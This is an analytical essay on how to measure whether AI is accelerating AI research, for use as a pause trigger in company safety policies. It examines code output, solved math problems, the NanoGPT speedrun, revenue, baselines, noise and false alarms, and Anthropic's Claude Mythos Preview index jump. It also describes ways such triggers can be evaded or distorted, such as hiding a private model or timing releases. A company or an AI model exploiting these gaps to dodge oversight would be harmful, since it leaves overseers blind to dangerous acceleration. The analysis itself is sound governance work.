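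Anthropic considers eight almost certainly an overstatement of the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa (2026), of METR, worked out how much research the extra code might represent, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. He supposes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI hasn't sped up the rest of their work. In the simplest economic model,

research output = (code)^½ × (other work)^½

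so eight times as much code gives √8, or 2.8 times as much research per person.

The answer hardly changes if code is much less useful without more of the other work. Researchers would then cut their coding time to about a third and spend the hours saved on other work. To produce eight times as much code in that time, they would need AI to make each hour of coding 23 times as productive. Research per person would still rise 2.75-fold.

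Research also needs computation, so Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that raises the gain per researcher to the power 0.55. A 2.8-fold gain per researcher then speeds up research as a whole by a factor of 1.77. By the same formula, doubling the overall pace would take a 3.5-fold gain per researcher, or about 12 times as much code.

All these figures assume that a line of code is worth what it used to be. In a METR experiment in early 2025, programmers who could use AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold. Kwa then estimates 1.84 to 2.08 times as much research per person, assuming that AI helps less with high-stakes code. Greenblatt's formula converts that to an overall speed-up of only 1.4 to 1.5 times.

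But wordiness probably doesn't explain the most recent growth. Code per person was 2.5 times the baseline at the end of 2025, then rose to 5.8 times and later to eight times. Kwa points out that AI already wrote most of the code when the figure was 2.5 times, and that newer models aren't noticeably wordier.

A bigger worry may be code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa has seen METR staff redo a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. At Anthropic, Claude has worked through long-deferred maintenance, including more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. That was useful work, but a company can clear a backlog only once, and the count may then fall while its models are still improving. The count could also level off because people can't review code any faster, and Anthropic describes human review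 as its new bottleneck.

Code output has also surged outside AI companies. Programmers made about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) on the code-hosting site GitHub in 2025. By mid-2026, they and their AI agents were making 275 million a week, 14 times the 2025 rate. The world's software is very unlikely to be improving 14 times as fast.

### Thirty-two of a hundred problems

A count of solutions to well-known open problems is harder to pad. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked mathematical problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in six months, more than in all of 1992–2025. The previous record for a year was four. The new pace, equivalent to 64 a year, is 16 times that record and at least 68 times the 1992–2025 average.

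These ratios are very large, but steady progress in AI could produce a similar burst. Mathematicians have spent decades solving the problems they could, so many of those left may be only slightly too hard for the best humans. Suppose that 100 problems have difficulties spread evenly from 10 to 12, and that AI ability starts at zero and rises by one unit a year. AI solves nothing for ten years, then 50 problems a year for two years, then nothing again. The real burst is strong evidence that AI has passed the level of the best mathematicians, but much weaker evidence of how fast it was improving at the time.

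Like any benchmark, the list has a ceiling, and at the recent pace AI would reach it in about a year. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) says the problems aren't easy to replace and fears that good ones may become scarce. It's easy to make up new problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but the answer to that one would teach mathematicians nothing.

A count of solved problems also gives every solution the same weight. The Riemann hypothesis, which an Anthropic employee proved in November with internal Claude models, adds one to the count, and so does the hundredth problem on the list. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes sorting open problems into tiers of significance with the help of mathematicians, but tiers only rank problems, so they don't show how many minor results equal one major one.

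OpenAI's release of 6 October can be counted in several ways. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports 722 papers on 372 problems. OpenAI's model fully solved 63% of the problems, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%. The release covered 90 of the problems on ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), a list that language models rank by importance. ProofAtlas sometimes ranks a large subproblem separately, so one proof can be counted more than once.

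OpenAI gave the model 4,000 problems, and each result took about three hours of ordinary computation. The company could probably have raised the count just by trying more problems. The release also gave all the results the same date, regardless of when the model found them. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

AI does not appear to inflate these counts with counterexamples, which can be easier to find than general proofs. Only 21% of the results in OpenAI's release were counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that they made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results from the past decade.

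A longer record exists for problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which a public website tracks. The first row below comes from Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), and the others come from monthly totals in *Erdős problems in the AI era*.

| Period | Problems marked solved per month |
|---|---|
| January 2024 to August 2025 | 5.6 |
| October to December 2025 | 17.3 |
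| January to March 2026 | 14.7 |
| April to June 2026 | 14.7 |
| July to September 2026 | 10.3 |

A twofold rule with the first row as its baseline would have fired in late 2025 and stopped firing by the summer of 2026. But in May 2026 an OpenAI model solved one of the best-known problems on the site, about distances between points in a plane.

The early jump came just after the site added a comment section, which attracted more people. Some of the "solutions" were also old. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported solving four problems and finding forgotten solutions to nine others. The later decline may partly reflect people leaving. Noga Alon of Princeton, for example, had solved a few dozen Erdős problems but stopped working on them once AI could solve them. The easiest problems may also have gone, although additions kept the number unsolved at around 640. Slow updating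 could also have contributed to the decline, as the site recorded only one newly solved problem between 9 September and 17 October.

### More records, smaller gains

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible on eight Nvidia chips. It is useful here because it gives both a count of results and a measure of what they achieved. METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

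The first 20 records brought the time down to about three minutes by January 2025.

| Measure | To January 2025 | January 2025 to March 2026 | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records per month | 2.5 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
| Halvings of training time per month | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Minutes saved per month | 5.3 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Contestants set records 1.6 times as often in the later period, but training time fell at a sixth of its earlier pace. Most of the early records used techniques that researchers had already published. Once contestants had used up that backlog, they had to invent more of their own, and a third of the later records used new ideas. Over the whole contest, techniques taken directly from published research made training 6.7 times as fast, and inventions made it 1.6 times as fast.

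The third record may have been the most valuable. It introduced Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's weights during training, which developers later used in large models such as Kimi K2. In a count of records, it is worth the same as the seventh, which upgraded a software library.

Progress was also uneven. The record stayed near three minutes until July 2025 and then fell by about 20% in three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. That was much faster than in the previous six months, but only a quarter of the pace in 2024.

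Counting experiments would be even worse. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks on a version of the contest that counts training steps, but they lowered the record by only 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. The main contest lists successes but not the failed attempts or the computation behind them, so METR can't tell how efficient AI agents were when they helped set four of the records.

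An evaluator can avoid the shrinking backlog by giving every model the same starting point. Anthropic asks each model to speed up the same slow training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of these speed-ups depends heavily on how much room for improvement the original code leaves.

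### Eighteen times the effort

In 2020, the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that research effort can rise many-fold without speeding up the result. They started from a simple identity:

growth rate of the result = research productivity × research effort

The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is the number of transistors on a computer chip, which grew by about 35% a year from the early 1970s to 2014. Sustaining that growth rate took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell to an eighteenth of its earlier level. The paper measures research effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

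If each unit of effort had kept producing the same number of papers and experiments, those counts would also have risen 18-fold. A pause rule set to trigger when they doubled would have fired after about ten years, even though chips were improving no faster than before.

This conclusion depends on measuring progress as percentage growth. If progress is instead measured as the number of transistors added per chip each year, it was roughly 400,000 times as large at the end as at the start, so each unit of research effort was achieving far more. But a trigger based on doublings would have the problem that Bloom and his co-authors describe, because steady growth would take more and more research.

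AI companies are increasing their research inputs much faster than chipmakers did. Kwa estimates that tripling computation every year multiplies the effective input to research by about 1.6 a year, even if the number and quality of researchers stay the same. A count of experiments would include all of that increase, though some of it may only keep progress steady as the remaining ideas get harder to find.

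### Measuring value in money

Erdős offered prizes for many of his problems, from $10 to thousands of dollars for those he considered hard or important. An evaluator could add up the prizes for solved problems instead of counting solutions, so that a dozen easy problems wouldn't outweigh one great one. Revenue similarly weights a whole company's work by what customers will pay for it. It has a true zero and combines very different kinds of work in one unit, and a company can't raise it by merging useless code.

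Revenue also depends on prices. Suppose the price of a given piece of AI work falls 13-fold in a year, about the rate at which the cost of a fixed benchmark score has been falling, and customers buy ten times as much. Revenue drops by 23% even though AI is doing ten times the work. Revenue can also double without any technical progress, if businesses adopt last year's model or a company wins customers from a rival.

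Some important advances have almost no market value. The October release included a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which Leech and colleagues call unprecedented in significance but of no practical use. A capability can also be dangerous even if no company could legally sell it.

The most serious problem for a pause trigger is that a company earns nothing directly when it uses a new model for its own research. It could keep its best model private and use it to speed up development of the next one, while reporting ordinary sales.

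An auditor with access to the company's accounts could check how the company divides its chips. If the company takes chips from paying customers to run AI researchers, the revenue it gives up is a rough minimum for what it expects their work to be worth. The company's forecast could be wrong, but the auditor would see a shift towards automated research before any new product went on sale.

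## Turning a series of scores into a rate

Every metric gives an evaluator a list of dated values. To get a rate from the list, the evaluator has to decide which models and dates to use, how far apart the dates should be, and what to compare the result with. These decisions can change whether a result crosses a twofold threshold, even when everyone agrees on the metric.

A raw rate can be unsteady. Epoch AI fits a straight line, rising 14 points a year, to the 13 reasoning models that set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index between September 2024 and June 2026. From one record to the next, however, the pace ranged from 1.7 points a year (GPT-5 to GPT-5 Pro) to 55 (Gemini 2.5 Pro to o3, 16 days later). Three of the 12 steps were more than twice as fast as the trend, so a trigger set at twice the trend rate and applied to each step would have fired three times, even though a straight line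 fits the progress over the whole period.

Requiring at least three months between the two models removes all three alarms. The fastest remaining step is 23 points a year, 1.6 times the trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a more extreme example of how short gaps can inflate a rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training computation. If that fivefold efficiency gain repeated every month for a year, the total gain would be about 244 million-fold (5^12).

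### Which models and which dates

Most analyses keep only frontier models, because companies also release many small, cheap models that would obscure the trend. The frontier can be defined for one company or for the whole industry. Anterola and colleagues compare each model with earlier ones from the same company, since they want to know whether a company's AI is speeding up its own research. They mention an industry-wide baseline as an alternative.

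A company's own record can rise quickly just because the company is catching up. On Epoch's figures, xAI's record rose from 130.8 with Grok-2 in December 2024 to 146.9 with Grok 4 in July 2025. That is 28 points a year, twice the industry trend. Grok 4 still fell just short of the overall record, and xAI gained only five points over the next seven months or so. An industry-wide frontier would exclude this kind of catch-up, but it would also miss a company whose AI really had doubled its pace of progress, until that company took the lead.

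The release schedule can also distort the measured rate. Suppose a company's models improve steadily by 14 points a year, and it releases one every six months, each seven points better than the last. An evaluator who compares the company's best scores at the start and end of each quarter will find a pace of 28 points a year in quarters with a release and zero in the others. Anterola and colleagues avoid this by dividing each gain by the time since the earlier model. Another remedy is to interpolate between successive records, as Epoch AI did in one version of its April study.

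More releases can also raise the record itself, because a record is the highest of several uncertain scores. If each score has a typical random error of two points, the highest score among four equally good models will be about two points too high on average. If the industry goes from one competitive model per quarter to four, it will therefore appear to gain nearly two months of progress from the extra releases alone.

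An evaluator can date a model by the end of its training, its first internal use or its public release. Anterola and colleagues would prefer the date when a model became available inside the company, but they expect to have to use the release date because companies don't always publish the internal date. The delay between the two distorts the measured pace only if it changes, because a constant delay cancels when one model's date is subtracted from another's. If a company finishes two models six months apart, but tests the first for four months before release and the second for only one, the releases are three months apart and the measured pace doubles, even if nobody timed a release to influence the rule.

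Anthropic's threshold counts expected progress, so the end date can be in the future. The day before Anthropic said in its November prospectus that the threshold had been met, it wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think that model had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the prospectus is about where the research is heading.

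Outside checks also add delay. METR published its review of Anthropic's 15 July models on 5 November, almost four months later. If progress runs at five times its old pace, that is enough time for more than a year and a half of normal progress.

### A baseline that catches up

The baseline can be a fixed period, such as 2024, or a moving one, such as the last three years. A moving baseline uses recent models and adjusts when the field changes, which seems fairer, but it also adjusts to the acceleration it is supposed to help detect. Anterola and colleagues insist on a fixed period for this reason.

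Suppose progress runs at a steady 14 points a year until year 0, and the pace then increases each year by 7 points a year.

| Year | Pace (points a year) | Ratio to fixed baseline | Ratio to average of previous three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 21 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 28 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 42 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 56 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 70 | 5 | 1.25 |

A twofold rule fires in year 2 and a fivefold rule in year 8 with the fixed baseline, but neither ever fires with the moving baseline, where the ratio drifts back towards one while the pace keeps rising. A moving baseline can also miss compound acceleration. If the pace doubles every year, the moving ratio settles at 3.4, so a fivefold rule never fires, even though progress after five years is 32 times as fast as at the start.

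The period used for a fixed baseline needs to be justified. Anterola and colleagues consider 2018–2024, which earlier versions of Anthropic's policy used, and 2024 alone, which OpenAI uses. The longer period allows a more precise estimate, but if progress was already speeding up, using 2024 alone will give a somewhat higher baseline and make the rule harder to trigger. The choice of baseline can matter more than the threshold factor. On Epoch's index, a fivefold rule would fire at about 32 points a year if the baseline came from models that preceded reasoning models, and at about 71 if it came from reasoning models.

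Anthropic has moved away from a fixed period. In its July 2026 text, one of the two baseline rates is the fastest extended rate seen without significant AI help. This rate never falls, and gradual acceleration raises it for as long as the company judges AI's help to be insignificant. Once the company judges that help to be significant, the rate stops rising, so the date of that judgement partly determines how fast progress must be to count as double.

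Choosing the fastest stretch also tends to select one that was fast partly by chance. Anthropic's policy helps by requiring a stretch of at least three model generations, but it sets no minimum in months. In early 2026, three successive OpenAI models set records on Epoch's index within 77 days, at a pace of 26 points a year. If a company counted a run like that as three generations, "double" would mean 52 points a year instead of 28.

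### Five times as fast for three months

Anterola and colleagues turned the companies' wordings into a formula in July 2026. They prefer Epoch's index as the measure, partly because METR's time horizons were running out of hard tasks. Number a company's frontier models in order, and let C_n be the score of model n and t_n its date. The rate of progress since the model k places earlier is

r = (C_n − C_(n−k)) / (t_n − t_(n−k))

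The rule fires if r is at least five times the baseline rate and the two models are at least three months apart. If a company releases frontier models every few weeks, the evaluator compares the new model with the most recent one that is at least three months older. The rule did not fire for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 model.

The factor of five comes from OpenAI, and three months is an interpretation of its "several months". Anterola and colleagues equate five times the speed for three months with Anthropic's doubling for a year because each would put a company 12 months ahead of its old trend. The company would make 24 months of progress in 12 months at double speed, or 15 months of progress in three months at five times the speed. The lead is (*s* − 1) × *T*, where *s* is the slope ratio and *T* is the length of the window.

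The equation assumes that OpenAI's 2024 baseline and Anthropic's older 2018–2024 baseline are the same. If the 2024 pace was 1.5 times the longer-run average, OpenAI's rule would require progress at 7.5 times that average, and the lead would be 19.5 months instead of 12.

The rules can trigger in different cases even when they share a baseline and require the same lead. A company that progresses at four times the baseline for a year gains a lead of 36 months without triggering the five-times rule. Anterola and colleagues accept this kind of gap because they want a floor that all three companies have already implicitly agreed to, so they choose the version that takes more advanced AI to trigger. They also call the rule conservative because it measures past progress. The company made that progress before the new model was available to help with research, so its next gain may come faster still.

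An evaluator could close the gap by tracking the lead itself and triggering the pause when it reaches 12 months. Factory quality inspectors use similar running totals. But unless the rule allows for small excesses, a pace only 10% above the baseline would trigger it after ten years.

The three-month minimum can hide a short burst of fast progress. Suppose the most recent model that meets the minimum is six months old, and the company progressed at the baseline rate for three months and at five times that rate for the next three. The formula gives three times the baseline, and the rule does not trigger until the company releases another model.

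For a score that grows exponentially, Anterola and colleagues take its logarithm first, so that the formula measures growth in doublings. For example, suppose time horizons double every seven months and the current one is four hours. Normal growth would bring it to 5.4 hours in three months. Five times the usual gain in hours would bring it to 10.9 hours, while five times the usual number of doublings would bring it to 17.7. Without the logarithm, the rule is easier to trigger from the start and gets easier every month. After about 16 months of steady doubling, the normal gain in hours would be five times the baseline. Taking the logarithm of an Epoch score wouldn't help in the same way, because the result would depend on the index's arbitrary zero.

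Anterola and colleagues don't make the rule depend on proof that AI caused the speed-up. They suggest checking whether scores on AI research tasks are also accelerating and whether the company suddenly started using more computation. But they argue that faster progress may call for more safety work whatever its cause, because it also brings forward dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

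### How much of a gain is noise

For recent frontier models, Epoch's 90% intervals extend about three points on either side of the score. That implies a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of about two points. A gain is the difference between two scores, so if their errors are independent, its standard error is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points.

At 14 points a year, normal progress over three months is 3.5 points and double speed brings seven. The extra 3.5 points are only 1.2 standard errors. The other windows work the same way:

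| Speed | Window | Points above normal progress | Standard errors above normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double | 3 months | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Double | 6 months | 7 | 2.5 |
| Double | 12 months | 14 | 4.9 |
| Five times | 1 month | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| Five times | 3 months | 14 | 4.9 |

If two rules require the same lead over the old trend, their results are equally easy to distinguish from noise. The five-times rule therefore gives as clear a result in three months as the twofold rule gives in a year, but it misses any speedup smaller than fivefold.

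A twofold rule with a three-month window would be close to useless on this index. Even with no real change in pace, noise would lift the measured gain to seven points, enough to trigger the rule, about one time in nine. Quarterly checks would therefore have roughly a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. With a one-year window, the chance of a false alarm is less than one in a million.

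Noise also hides real accelerations. If the pace has exactly doubled, the measured ratio is as likely to fall below two as above it, however long the window. To catch a true doubling 95% of the time, an evaluator has to set the threshold below two. With a year of data, the threshold could be 1.67 times the baseline pace, and normal progress would exceed it only about once in 2,000 measurements. With three months of data, the threshold would have to be two thirds of the baseline pace, and normal progress would exceed it about two times in three.

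Testing more models improves the precision of the estimated rate less than waiting longer does. If an evaluator fits a line to five models spread evenly over a year instead of using only the first and last, the standard error of the rate falls from 2.8 points a year to 2.5. Using two models two years apart cuts it to 1.4, but a two-year window is far too long for a pause rule.

The calculation may be somewhat pessimistic. Epoch's 13 record-setting models scatter around the trend line with a standard deviation of only about 1.2 points, probably because models that take the same tests share some of their errors and because a list of records leaves out low scores. With an error of 1.2 points per model, three months of progress at twice the baseline rate would differ from the baseline by about two standard errors, which is still weak evidence for stopping work. But the calculation treats the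 baseline as exact, and a baseline drawn from just two models a year apart would be uncertain by 20%.

### Simulated accelerations

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested how quickly an evaluator could notice a sudden acceleration, using simulated data in which the date of the acceleration was known. In the example settings, 600 models appear over ten years, and their capability rises steadily until the start of 2027, when it suddenly begins to rise faster. Thirty benchmarks get harder at a constant rate throughout. Each model takes a random quarter of them, and the researchers discard scores near 0% or 100%. Random scatter around the capability trend equals about a month of progress, similar to the scatter among real record-setting models in Epoch's data.

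They then gave only the scores to the method behind Epoch's index and fitted a line with one bend to the resulting frontier. This detection method had to work out the date of the bend from the scores and reported an acceleration if the slope ratio passed a set threshold. They tested speed-ups of two, four and eight times, noise from half to four times the usual level, and versions in which all models or only a quarter of them accelerated.

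With ordinary noise and all models accelerating, the method detected a doubling within two to three months. It detected larger speed-ups hardly any sooner, perhaps because it needs a few new record-setters regardless of the speed-up's size. Noise mattered much more, and raising it from the lowest level to the highest made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when a quarter did.

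A detection time of two to three months sounds much better than the noise calculation suggests, but the method also raises many false alarms. Its false-alarm rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record. A detector that goes off easily will also go off soon after a real change. Epoch AI's shorter account of the study gives the detection time but not the false-alarm rate, which makes the method look more reliable than it is.

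Suppose there is a 10% chance that progress has doubled, and the method never misses a doubling. With a 38% false-alarm rate, only 23% of its alarms would be genuine. Even at the lowest false-alarm rate, 14%, fewer than half would be genuine. The paper therefore recommends using the method to flag possible accelerations for people to investigate. It calls the method "fairly ad hoc" and suggests borrowing better techniques from statisticians who test data as it arrives.

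The simulations also make the task easier by having the pace jump on a single day. As Epoch acknowledges, real acceleration may be gradual. If the pace climbs evenly from 14 to 28 points a year over two years, the best-fitting bent line has slopes of 17.5 and 24.5, for a ratio of 1.4. The pace has doubled by the end of the period, but a rule that requires a twofold ratio between the slopes wouldn't fire.

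### Choosing the breakpoint after seeing the data

An analyst who can choose the breakpoint and the endpoints can find an acceleration in almost any uneven series. Among Epoch's 13 reasoning models, for example, the record score rose by 9.5 points a year from o1 (December 2024) to GPT-5 Pro (October 2025), and by 21 points a year from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026). With GPT-5 Pro as the breakpoint, the slope ratio is 2.2, enough to trigger a twofold rule.

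Using the whole series with the same breakpoint adds one model at each end. The rates become 12.8 and 18.2 points a year, and the ratio falls to 1.4. The first calculation gave a higher ratio because it started just after a large jump and stopped just before a small one. Dividing the series at GPT-5 Pro also raises the ratio, because that model scored about two points below the trend line, which lowers the slope before it and raises the slope after it.

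Searching every possible date by computer has the same effect, even if nobody intends to mislead. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm on one date, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of at least one. Neighbouring breakpoints share most of their data, so trying 5,000 dates raises the risk less than 5,000 independent tests would, but the best of them will still look more impressive than a date fixed in advance. Repeated checking adds to the problem, because Davidson's two-monthly measurements would give a rule six chances a year to fire by luck.

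The cleanest solution is to fix the breakpoint in advance, but nobody knows when AI will start to speed up research. A date borrowed from another metric may not fit, since Epoch AI placed the break in its index in April 2024 and the one in METR's time horizons in October. If the analyst has to estimate the date from the data, an evaluator can require the bent line to predict the scores of models released after the analyst chose it, much as Epoch did when it compared its eight kinds of curve.

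The evaluator can also run the entire search, including the choice of dates and models, on thousands of simulated histories with steady progress. If 38% of them produce a slope ratio above two, the evaluator can raise the required ratio or lengthen the window until false alarms are rare enough for an alarm to justify a pause.

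## The Claude Mythos Preview jump and its several growth rates

In April 2026, Anthropic ran a bent-line test on its own models. It had just finished Claude Mythos Preview, which was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model introduced the company's own measure of how fast its models improve, and reported that the later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one. Anthropic still concluded that it hadn't met its threshold, a doubling of progress that AI helped to cause.

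### An index that outsiders can't recompute

The Anthropic ECI applies Epoch's published method to more data, from about 300 models (mostly from Epoch's dataset) and hundreds of benchmarks (mostly internal). Few models have scores on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the link between the two sets is weak, and Anthropic warns against comparing its scores with Epoch's. Anthropic published the scores only as a plot, which the blog post *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* calls "pretty but hard to read", so anyone who wanted the numbers had to estimate them from the positions of the points.

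Anthropic kept each model's highest-scoring setting and dropped any model that didn't score higher than all of Anthropic's earlier models. It then calculated the slope ratio three times, placing the breakpoint at a different one of the three models before Mythos Preview each time.

Anthropic also recalculated the index for each past release date, using only the data available at the time, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend at release. This is a sensible check against false alarms, but the company gives no false-alarm rate. It acknowledges that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with the data and method.

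The biggest concern was the choice of benchmarks, because most were too easy for Mythos Preview and only a few could show how far ahead of the older models it was. When Anthropic refitted the index in June, the model's 95% interval ran from 156.2 to 162.8, a range equal to almost six months of normal progress.

### Four ratios from one jump

Anterola and colleagues read the scores off the plot and applied their own rule. They put Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) at 145, Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) at 152 and Mythos Preview (7 April) at 161. Their baseline was 16.4 points a year, based on the 16 points that Anthropic's models gained in the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

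Mythos Preview gained 16 points over Opus 4.5 in 134 days, a rate of 43.6 points a year, or 2.66 times the baseline. Opus 4.6 is not the starting point because it was only 61 days older than Mythos Preview, short of the three-month minimum. Measured from Opus 4.6, the gain is nine points in 61 days, which is 53.9 points a year, or 3.29 times the baseline.

| Calculation | Earlier rate (points a year) | Later rate (points a year) | Ratio | Twofold | Fivefold |
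|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lines split at Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | No | No |
| Anterola and colleagues, from Opus 4.5 | 16.4 | 43.6 | 2.66 | Yes | No |
| Anterola and colleagues, from Opus 4.6 | 16.4 | 53.9 | 3.29 | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, lines split at Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 | Yes | No |

The baselines are nearly the same, so almost all the disagreement is about the later rate. Two of the calculations start at Opus 4.5, but one gives a ratio above two and the other a ratio below two, probably because Opus 4.5 scored low for its date. Extending the baseline trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives about 150 in November 2025, five points above the score that Anterola and colleagues read for Opus 4.5. Part of the 16-point gain would then be Anthropic catching up with its own trend. Starting from 150 instead of 145 gives a ratio of 1.8, close to Anthropic's 1.86.

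The two calculations that start at Opus 4.6 each depend on the gain between just two models. Anthropic's slope implies a gain of about 11 points in the 61 days between them, while Anterola and colleagues read a gain of nine and warn that their readings are imprecise. Over such a short period, an error of one point changes the ratio by 0.37.

The ratio also depends on which date is used for Mythos Preview, which was available inside the company from 24 February. Using that date instead of the announcement date shortens the interval since Opus 4.5 to 92 days and raises the ratio from 2.66 to 3.9. This overstates the pace, because Opus 4.5 was presumably also in use inside the company before its release.

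None of these choices raises the ratio to five. Under the three-month rule, Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to trigger a pause with a fivefold threshold.

### The same jump over a longer window

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview, gives a more useful figure. The company fitted one straight line to the scores of its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend.

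Suppose the company makes normal progress throughout, apart from one jump worth *J* months of it. Over a window of *T* months, it makes *T* + *J* months of progress, so

*slope ratio* = 1 + *J*/*T*

With *J* at 5.1, the same jump gives a ratio of 3.6 over a two-month window, 2.1 over four and a half months, and 1.4 over a full year. A twofold rule fires on this jump if its window is shorter than 5.1 months, and a fivefold rule fires if its window is shorter than about five and a half weeks.

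A single five-month jump is well short of the extra year of progress that Anthropic's threshold requires. The fast pace would have had to continue to meet the threshold, and Anthropic said in April that it didn't know whether that would happen.

### Why Anthropic said no

Anthropic uses its index mainly to rule out acceleration by AI, reasoning that if overall progress hasn't sped up, AI can't have sped it up. When the index did show a speed-up, the company had to look for the cause, and it gave four reasons for thinking that AI hadn't doubled the pace.

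Anthropic regards its interviews with the people behind the model as the most direct evidence. They attributed the gains to specific advances in human research, made without significant help from the weaker AI models available at the time. Anthropic admits that it can substantiate this evidence the least in public, because the advances are secret, though it gave outside reviewers more detail. Zvi Mowshowitz offers a simpler explanation in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was larger. Size would also explain a jump without AI doing the research, but outsiders can't check how much of the gain came from it.

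Another reason was that staff had overestimated the model's own research contributions. In the first weeks of internal use, they credited Mythos Preview with several major ones, but Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. The company acknowledges a selection bias, since it followed up claims that AI had done a lot. If staff can misjudge AI's part this badly, their accounts of advances made without AI should be checked too.

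Anthropic also argued that the slope reflects what happened before Mythos Preview existed, so even if AI sped up the work on it, earlier models were responsible. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* replies that this gets the implication backwards, because if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger one should cause a larger one. The reply seems right to me only if AI did cause the earlier speed-up, which Anthropic denies.

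The fourth reason concerned productivity. Anthropic asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI, and the geometric mean of their answers was about fourfold. Research also needs computation to test ideas at scale, so the company estimated that overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. It said that doubling the pace of progress through productivity gains would take roughly ten times the gain it had observed, or about fortyfold.

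### Fourfold or fortyfold

Redwood Research disputes that last figure. It starts from the formula that Kwa applied to Anthropic's code output, in which speeding up all of a company's staff by a factor *L* speeds up its software research by *L* to the power 0.55. It then assumes that software research accounts for two thirds of AI progress and that larger training runs account for the rest:

*overall pace* = ⅔ · *L*^0.55 + ⅓

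Speeding up staff fourfold makes overall progress about 1.75 times as fast, and doubling the overall pace takes a staff speed-up of only 5.3 times. Redwood Research considers exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 plausible, and the result changes a great deal within that range. Anthropic hasn't published its own model, but its fortyfold figure corresponds to an exponent of about 0.25 in this formula.

| Exponent | Overall pace if staff work four times as fast | Staff speed-up needed to double the pace |
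|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (implied by Anthropic's figure) | 1.3 | 39 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

At the top of the range, the survey result alone would have met the speed part of Anthropic's threshold.

But Redwood Research doesn't believe the survey result. Its best guess is that AI helped about as much as having everyone work 1.55 times as fast, which by the same formula raises the overall pace by only 18%. The wording of the question matters, because the tasks that AI speeds up fourfold may include many that nobody would have bothered with before. Anthropic later described the survey as an informal, opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses, and cautioned against relying on quick answers to such a question. METR also suspects that staff overestimated the gain.

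The critics mostly accept Anthropic's conclusion but not its safety margin. If speeding up staff fivefold is enough to double progress, a company could go from a harmless speed-up to the threshold within a few model generations, whereas it would have much longer to prepare if doubling took a fortyfold speed-up.

Anthropic gave most weight to its daily experience that the model was nowhere near replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. The index doesn't measure this experience. In a separate survey of 18 staff, one thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. The company held its overall conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

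### Back on the line, then above it

Opus 4.7 was the first test of whether the faster pace would continue. It scored about one point above the old trend line, within the normal error. This fits the idea that Mythos Preview's size had lifted it above the trend, but it is weak evidence on whether Mythos Preview was speeding up research, since the two models came out nine days apart.

From June onwards, Anthropic compared each new model with the line it had fitted before Mythos Preview. This is a better test than a slope ratio over a short window, because later models should stay the same distance above the old line after a one-off jump but keep moving further above it after a lasting speed-up.

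| Model | Score | Other scores from the same fit | Anthropic's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 155.5 | Opus 4.7: 154.1; Mythos Preview: 158.3 | Not a frontier model, so slope ratios unchanged |
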